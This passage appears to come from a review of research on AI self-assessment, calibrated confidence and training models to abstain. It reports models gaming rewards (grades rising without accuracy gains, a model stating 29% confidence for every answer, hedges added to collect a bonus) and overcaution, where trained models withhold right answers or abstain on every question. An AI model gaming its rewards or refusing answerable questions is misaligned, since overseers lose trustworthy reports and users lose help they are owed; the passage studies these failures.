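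Other studies give reasons to distrust a veto based on stated confidence. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked models from four open families about real facts and plausible inventions, and found that the models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher stated confidence only 28–36% of the time, so a veto on the least confident answers would have removed mostly right ones. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, even in reasoning models. This is a problem for both sides, because a self-assessment that mostly reflects the model's readiness to keep an answer is neither a good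 check on that answer nor the separate process that Agolli describes.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested something close to a veto. Models gained a point for a right answer, lost λ points for a wrong one and scored nothing for abstaining, so they should have answered only if their confidence was at least λ/(1 + λ), or about 91% with a penalty of 10. They almost never abstained, even under much larger penalties. When the researchers withheld answers whose stated confidence was below the threshold, all ten models lost fewer points on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. But every model still scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. The result shows that the models should have abstained far more often, but not that their self-assessments were good at picking out the wrong answers.

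A model can also contain information about its errors without using it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of a small model as it solved mathematics problems. The classifier separated right solutions from wrong ones with a score of 95%, while the model's average stated confidence was 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. The researchers tried four ways of using this finding to improve the model's answers, and none helped much. Such a signal would be good enough for Agolli's example, but only if the model used it when deciding what to keep.

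Agolli adds that all such studies measure whether answers are correct, whereas his argument needs a signal of whether the reasoning was sound. People can reach true conclusions by bad reasoning, and false ones by reasoning well from bad information. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a classifier could detect almost perfectly when a model was working from corrupted information, but not whether the model's final answer was wrong. Agolli accepts that nobody has yet shown that any current system fits his description.

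### Why agreement is a poor goal

A developer might give up the veto and instead train an agent so that its conclusions and self-assessments agree. Agolli objects that a conflict between them doesn't show which is mistaken. He contrasts the security agent with an auditing agent that finds two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, so the agent's self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion as unsupported, but the agent keeps it. Both agents believe something their self-assessments reject, but only the auditing agent should drop its conclusion.

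Counting conflicts doesn't help either. Imagine two groups of 1,000 warned cases, each with 100 well-founded conclusions. In both groups, the agent keeps 140 conclusions and its self-assessment rejects everything. Of the 140, 95 are well-founded in the first group and 45 in the second. A veto would lower the first agent's score from 50 to 0 and raise the second's from −50 to 0. If the developer instead made the self-assessment approve whatever the agent keeps, which Agolli calls an echo, the number of correct self-assessments would rise from 900 to 950 in the first group and fall to 850 in the second. Both groups have the same pattern of conflict, so the developer can't use it to decide which change to make.

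Training that rewards agreement between an agent's conclusions and its self-assessment can therefore succeed by making the agent drop good conclusions or by making the self-assessment approve bad ones. Agolli knows of no study that trains for such agreement, but he cites an experiment by Africa and Ting in which models' own grades determined their rewards. The grades went up without a matching gain in accuracy. Complete agreement would also make the self-assessment useless, because it would only repeat the agent's decision.

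### Criticism without a veto

Agolli proposes a principle he calls Comparative Authority. When an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, the rejection is a reason to examine the conclusion, but not automatically to withdraw it. A developer should let the self-assessment force withdrawals only if there is evidence that this makes the agent better at separating sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. The self-assessment must also be open to correction, but it must keep some independent checks so that it doesn't merely repeat the judgments it is assessing.

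Criticism can be useful even when it can't veto a conclusion. Suppose the agent in the worked example has to report the 140 conclusions it kept. It gains a point for each well-founded conclusion it reports and loses a point for each ill-founded one. For 0.2 points, it can have a conclusion verified and withhold it if it is ill-founded.

| Conclusions | Report unchecked | Verify first | Withhold |
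|---|---|---|---|
| 39 approved | 37 | 30.2 | 0 |
| 101 disputed | 13 | 36.8 | 0 |

The agent should report the approved conclusions at once and verify the disputed ones, for a total score of 73.8. Reporting everything unchecked would score 50, and withholding every disputed conclusion would score 37. The self-assessment is wrong about most of the disputed conclusions, but its objections still help the agent identify which conclusions are worth verifying.

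In the security case, the agent could continue to believe that the function is unsafe, mark the finding as contested, and test the attack on an isolated copy of the software. It could also postpone irreversible steps, such as publishing the flaw, until the test is done. The kind of check matters, since in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, prompting a model again whenever the classifier flagged an answer corrected wrong answers and made right ones wrong at similar rates.

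The agent may not need to be akratic at all. Agolli concedes that the share of disputed conclusions that are well-founded, 56%, may be too low to justify outright belief. An agent that could combine its signal with its check would have a credence of 0.56 in a disputed conclusion and 0.97 in an approved one, with no internal conflict. Agolli agrees that the best repair is to give the self-assessment the missing information. Akrasia is therefore at most a second-best state for an agent whose parts can't share information.

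### Whether this licenses stubbornness

A stubborn agent could also keep its conclusions against criticism, and its developer could always claim that it was responding to a hidden signal. Agolli answers that a stubborn agent keeps its beliefs whether or not the warnings are accurate. The agent in his example, by contrast, drops 95% of its ill-founded conclusions and keeps 95% of its well-founded ones. It also can't argue, as Roxanne did about her fuel gauge, that its past conclusions were right because it reached them, so somebody has to compare those conclusions with the facts.

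This answer works well for an agent with a known record but carries considerable risk for an untested one. Suppose an agent keeps 140 of its 1,000 warned conclusions but picks them at random. About 14 will be well-founded and 126 ill-founded, for a score of −112. It will seem just as selective as the agent with the signal, which scores 50. A developer who can't tell which agent they have should prefer the veto unless they are at least 69% sure that theirs has the signal, since 0.69 × 50 is about equal to 0.31 × 112. Comparative Authority calls for evidence before anyone imposes a veto. When the critic has a strong record and nobody has tested the agent's persistence, it seems more sensible to require evidence before lifting one. The case for lifting it is stronger if the agent must verify disputed conclusions before anyone relies on them.

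### Whether the comparison restarts the regress

Somebody still has to judge whether the agent or its self-assessment is better informed, and that judgment could be wrong too. If the agent had to make this judgment each time the two disagreed, the regress of doubt would start again. Agolli avoids this by having people gather evidence about both processes over many cases. As with Roush's rule, the agent can then act on the record, and it needs a further correction only if there is evidence that the record is misleading.

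Such a record is harder to get than the example suggests. The 1,000 warned cases included only 101 disputes, and the agent was right in 57 of them. A fair coin tossed 101 times would come up heads at least 57 times in about 12% of trials, so even after checking all 1,000 cases, a developer couldn't be confident that the agent was the better judge. The developer also has to know the right verdict in each case, which may be impossible if an AI system is doing work that nobody can check. A record from one kind of task may not apply to another. Agolli notes that classifiers trained to detect a model's errors on one set of questions often do much worse on a different set.

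A developer may therefore have to ask whether a new case is enough like the old ones, and there may be little evidence about that. But once the agent notices that its processes disagree, it can send the disputed conclusion for an independent check without knowing which process is better informed.

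## What training for humility does to confidence, hedging and abstention

A developer can also try to prevent wrong answers earlier, by training a model to say "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong. The effect depends on what the training rewards, and some rewards teach a model to withhold answers it could have given.

### How a reward for abstaining works

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. A model with a 5% chance of being right averages 0.05 points by guessing and 0 by saying it doesn't know, so training encourages it to guess.

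Now let abstention earn *r* points, where *r* is between 0 and 1, and let *p* be the model's chance of being right. On average,

answering earns *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

abstaining earns *r*

so the model gains by answering only when *p* is greater than *r*. If *r* is 0.3, it should answer a question it has a 40% chance of getting right and abstain on one where its chance is 20%.

To see what happens as *r* rises, imagine 1,000 questions. The model has a 95% chance of being right on 400 of them, 70% on 300, 40% on 200 and 10% on the last 100.

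| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 680 | 320 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 670 | 230 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 590 | 110 | 300 | 90 |
| 0.8 | 380 | 20 | 600 | 300 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 680 |

With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, the model makes 90 fewer errors but also gives 10 fewer right answers. At 0.8, it abstains on 600 questions, half of which it would have got right. At 0.96, it never answers, because its chance of being right is at most 95% on any question.

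Whether this is too cautious depends on how much harm an error does. Compared with abstaining, a right answer gains 1 − *r* and a wrong one loses *r*, so when *r* is 0.8, an error loses four times as much as a right answer gains. That might suit questions about drug doses, but it would make a model too cautious to be useful in a pub quiz. A developer who raises *r* just to make a model humbler has in effect decided that errors are very harmful.

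The model doesn't have to calculate *p*, but it needs some internal signal of how likely it is to be right. Without one, it can only treat all questions alike. It then does best by answering everything if its overall accuracy is above *r* and nothing if it is below *r*.

### What happened when researchers varied the reward

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as an extra option. They took away a point for each wrong answer, which changes the threshold. Answering now earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so the model gains by answering only if

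*p* > (1 + *r*) / 2

With this penalty, a reward of 0.3 requires a 65% chance of being right, and even a reward of 0 requires 50%.

| Reward for abstaining | Chance needed to answer | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 55.7% / 27% / 16% |
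| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10.3% / 41% |

Before this training, and without the "I don't know" option, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right. After training with the highest reward for abstaining, it abstained on all of them. This was close to the best it could do under that reward, since answering everything would have scored about −6 points per 100 questions and always saying "I don't know" scored 30. The reward was therefore at fault for making the model useless to anyone asking these questions.

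Qwen was more selective. At the highest reward, its right answers fell from 67.5% to 48%, while its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. It was right on 82% of the questions it answered. If training changed nothing else, it would have been right on only about 47% of those it declined. Judged by the reward, it chose well when to abstain, but a user would still lose almost 29% of the right answers the model used to give.

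Jha and colleagues conclude that rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3 reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. But Granite stopped answering altogether at the top of that range, so their conclusion is too favorable there. They tested the trained models on only about 100 questions, so a figure near 50% could easily be off by ten percentage points. Granite's change is far too large to be due to chance, but some of the smaller differences may be.

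On open-ended mathematics, Granite had the opposite problem and almost never abstained. Before training, it said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time. The training compared eight responses to each question, so it could reward abstention only if at least one of the eight was an abstention. After training with a reward of −0.25, the model still never abstained.

Jha and colleagues therefore first showed Granite examples in which the answer was "I don't know". One version put this answer on a random 30% of the examples, and another put it only on questions that Granite had got wrong. The second version worked worse, even though it tied the abstentions to actual ignorance. After further training with a reward of −0.5, the model from the random version abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems and got 57% of the others right. The model trained on its own errors abstained on 44% and got only 39%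 of the others right, although it had been right on about half of all the problems before any training. Jha and colleagues suspect that the second version contained too many abstentions, at about 60% of the examples, for the model to recover; even accurate examples of ignorance can mainly teach a model that "I don't know" is a common answer.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A user might prefer to state in the question how confident a model must be to answer, since a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong quiz answer. Adam Kalai and colleagues have proposed that tests of language models state this threshold, to make the value of an abstention explicit. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models follow such a rule. Moon scored a right answer 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t*, and instructed the model in the prompt to abstain if its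 chance of being right was below *t*.

Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. In half of the conditions, the prompt also contained a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The average abstention rates were:

| Prompt | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
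| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line made the models abstain much more often, while changing the threshold made almost no difference. Without the line, the models even abstained slightly less as the threshold rose. On up to 40% of the questions, depending on the model, they declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a higher one, which makes no sense if their estimate of their chances of being right stayed the same.

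The models may have lacked a usable estimate, so Moon showed them a candidate answer, told them how likely it was to be right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it. In this setting, they barely applied the threshold even when given the estimate.

Larger models may do better. Moon notes that the four leading models in Kalai's own test abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, they still scored lower than a model that always abstained would have, so they were answering too often.

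Moon also tried training one model, OLMo 3, to abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, which it had not seen in training, it answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 0.5. When Moon also asked for a reply of only a few words, the share it answered at 0.75 rose from 1% to more than 90%. Whether the model abstained evidently depended much more on the wording of the prompt than on its chance of being right.

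### Calibrated confidence and humble wording

To reward calibrated confidence, a developer can have the model state a probability *x* with each answer and charge it the squared distance between *x* and the truth, as the Brier score does. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average penalty is

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so the penalty is smallest when *x* equals *p*, and either understating or overstating confidence increases it. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the average penalty is 0.09 if it states 90%, 0.10 if it states 100%, and 0.18 if it states 60%.

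Suppose human raters like a modest tone and give 0.2 extra points to any answer containing "I may be wrong". The bonus is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so the model earns most by adding the phrase to every answer, and users then learn nothing from it. A reward for abstaining does depend on accuracy, but only on whether the model's chance of being right is above or below the threshold.

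Training for calibration can fail as well. Moon trained OLMo 3 to state a corrected estimate of its chance of being right, and two of the three resulting versions stated 29% for nearly every answer. This removed most of the model's overconfidence on average, but giving the same estimate every time doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to vary its confidence usefully.

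Even a well-chosen hedge can mislead if the listener understands it differently. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the numbers that people attach to 115 expressions of uncertainty, from 0 for "impossible" to 0.99 for "definite", and used them to interpret the hedges of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The hedges predicted which answers were right better than chance in seven of eight tests. But the models often used words such as "possible" when they were considerably less uncertain than a person using the same word would be, so a user would overestimate their doubt.

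### Training a model to react as if it were incapable

Developers also train models on examples of how a certain character talks. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested whether such examples affect more than tone. They started from Aaron Beck's theory, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, that a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes what a person notices, how they explain and react to events, and whether they try.

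Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, as someone who believed they were worthless, worthy, unlovable, lovable, incapable or capable. It wrote about 343 reactions for each belief, all to the same events, and the reactions seldom named the belief. The researchers then trained a separate copy of each of ten open models on each set. The models chose among six replies to each of 96 situations in a questionnaire written by clinicians. On the parts that the training had not covered, such as how to explain an event, they chose the reply matching their trained belief 31–41% of the time, compared with 17% before training.

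To see whether this affected other tasks, Wu and colleagues compared "incapable" copies with "capable" ones in five pairs, built from three of the models:

| Behaviour | Incapable compared with capable |
|---|---|
| Answering "I don't know" to factual questions | 6.8 to 15.8 points more often |
| Stopping after being told that an answer is wrong | 9.2 to 13.9 points more often |
| Stated confidence, on a scale of 1 to 9 | 0.7 to 2.3 lower |

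When "I don't know" was not an option, both copies in each pair got almost the same number of questions right, so the incapable copies did not know less. But on the questions that both got right, the incapable copies were 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to choose "I don't know" when they could. For Qwen3-8B, the incapable copy chose it 20.3% of the time and the other copy 3.6%. Only three of the 173 situations behind the training examples concerned knowing something or taking a test, so the copies can hardly have learned this from examples of abstention.

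Training on incapability increased abstention more than training on the other negative beliefs did, as the theory predicted. But training on any of the negative beliefs lowered confidence, and worthlessness lowered it about as much as incapability. In two of the three models, copies trained to react as if they were worthless also gave up after criticism almost as readily as those trained on incapability.

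These comparisons don't show how much the incapable training raised abstention and how much the capable training lowered it. Wu and colleagues also measured the probabilities of preset replies instead of letting the models write freely. Because the questions were multiple-choice, some of the right answers must have been lucky guesses, so a few of the abstentions may have been honest. But luck doesn't explain the difference within each pair, because both copies had the same chance of guessing right.

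A developer who fills a model's training data with self-deprecating remarks to make it sound modest might, without meaning to, get some of the same effects as training it to consider itself incapable. In most of the cases Wu and colleagues tried, stating that belief in a model's prompt also made it abstain or give up more often. They recommend that developers check first-person training data for the beliefs it expresses as well as for its content.

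### What developers say they want

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants for its Claude models, asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It says that honesty sometimes takes courage, for example to disagree with an expert when there is good reason, and asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". It calls deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy or placate people "epistemic cowardice" and treats them as violations of its honesty standards. It also says that Claude should never regard an unhelpful response as automatically safe, which amounts to a warning against setting *r*, the reward for abstaining, too high.

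Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude, but admits that the model's behaviour may not always match it. Fortune (2026) reports that the constitution also expresses concern for Claude's "psychological security", both for Claude's own sake and because a lack of it might affect Claude's judgment and safety. Wu and colleagues' results give some support to the second reason, since training their models to hold a belief about themselves changed which questions they would answer.

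OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, is less specific about the danger of excessive doubt in its passages on uncertainty. The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the harm from a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi's overview of an earlier version, shows "Express uncertainty" ranked below avoiding factual errors. It is a guideline, the kind of default that context overrides most easily.

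IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Internal Philosopher Claims Claude Shows Signs of 'Anxiety'* reports that Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, said newer Claude models can fall short of these aims by entering "criticism spirals". They seem to expect criticism before they have properly begun a task, and then hedge, apologize too much or agree too readily. She suspects that they learned this from the many complaints about earlier models in their training data. Times of AI reports that she said an older model, Claude Opus 3, seemed more secure.

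Askell was describing what she had observed, and neither report measures how often such spirals occur or tests what causes them. Wu and colleagues make her explanation more plausible. They found that reactions presented as another person's thoughts also changed how models answered about themselves, though less than reactions presented as the model's own. But they did not test complaints about AI systems or study Claude. Askell advises users to say what they want instead of listing what to avoid, and to tell the model that it may disagree.

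A later model, Claude Opus 4.8, prompted similar remarks. In June 2026, thezvi's *Opus 4.8 Part 2* relayed Anthropic's finding that the model "hedges frequently" in interviews about its own welfare, along with users' reports that it seemed less confident than earlier models. Thezvi guesses that this is related to the effort to make it more honest. The interviews are weak evidence of a general habit because they concerned whether the model has experiences, which nobody knows.

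### How often models still guess

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 142 factual questions, both in complete form and with an essential detail removed. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models' wrong answers usually came without a warning, which suggests that too much doubt is not the main problem.

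The models asked for clarification or declined on only about a third of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions. Across both kinds of question, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Wrong answers to incomplete questions contained a hedge about as often as wrong answers to complete ones (27.3% and 22.3%), although the models were guessing which chief the question referred to. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed.

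Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, at 64% against 40%. But the wording separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of only 56%, where chance would score 50%. Unhedged answers were also seldom emphatic, since only 2% of wrong answers used words such as "definitely". The researchers told the models to be concise and turned their reasoning off or down as far as possible, which may have left less room for doubts.

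To measure guessing with a single figure, testers can take the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculate the share it gets wrong instead of declining. A low rate is good only if the model also answers the questions it can, and the rate doesn't show whether it abstains too much. Suppose one model gets 600 out of 1,000 questions right, gets 16 wrong and declines 384. Another gets 100 right, gets 36 wrong and declines 864. Both have a rate of 4%, but the second may be withholding hundreds of right answers. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

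The same model can be both overconfident and excessively cautious. In Moon's experiment, the final version of Tulu 3 abstained on 4% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75, and on 76% once the prompt contained the line about abstaining, although its knowledge was the same in both cases. A developer might add more training for humility after seeing only the first result, or remove some after seeing only the second.

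### Which safeguards address paralysis

Tying each doubt to specific evidence deals with one cause of endless hedging. If a model says "You haven't said which chief you mean," the user can add that detail, and the model then has no further reason for that doubt. "I may be wrong" applies to every answer, so nothing the user says can remove it. The evidence can also be a general track record. Under Roush's rule, a record showing that a model is right on 60% of questions about minor officials is a good reason for 60% confidence. But a model could make up a plausible reason for a doubt that has some other cause, so developers would have to check whether the model is wrong more often when it gives those reasons.

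A model could also state its uncertainty only once for each claim. When people hear several expressions of probability in one statement, they tend to average them, according to research that Duan and colleagues cite. If a model called an answer definite (99%) and then added that it was a toss-up (50%), a listener who averaged the two would end up at about 75%. Extra caveats can therefore lower a listener's confidence in a well-supported answer, even when they reflect no new reason for doubt. The model should instead combine its doubts into one estimate. If an answer depends on two independent facts, each 90% likely, the model can say it is about 81% sure. This avoids repeated hedges, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate or stop a model from abstaining too often.

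A limit on rechecks addresses paralysis most directly because it guarantees that the model will stop. Blocking every recheck reduced the reasoning models' accuracy somewhat, whereas blocking only the kinds that had rarely found anything hardly reduced it. A sensible limit would therefore depend on what past checks have achieved, with a fixed maximum to end loops. Abstaining every time the model reaches the limit would only replace endless hedging with silence. The model would do better to give its best-supported answer with its current confidence, and to abstain only if that confidence is too low for the purpose.

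Outside verification can enforce an abstention rule that a model doesn't follow. Moon had each model answer every question and then judge whether its answer was right. A separate program corrected this judgment using a record of the model's right and wrong answers, and released the answer only if the corrected figure was above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the program released 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. The same models answered only 7% of the questions when the prompt contained the "I abstain" line, so they had withheld many answers worth giving. At a threshold of 0.9, the program released 4% of the answers, and 89% of those were right.

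The program's performance depended on its record. When Moon applied the record from one collection of trivia questions to another, the program released too many wrong answers at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than if it had withheld everything. For OLMo 3 at the same threshold, the program did not beat withholding everything with a record of 100 answers, but it did with 200.

The program also had no information about the answer except the model's own opinion. Someone who looks the answer up or runs the code gets new evidence. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should be able to trust AI agents partly because others can test what the agents tell them. A model that gives a source for a date, or a test for a piece of code, can state its answer plainly and let the user check it.
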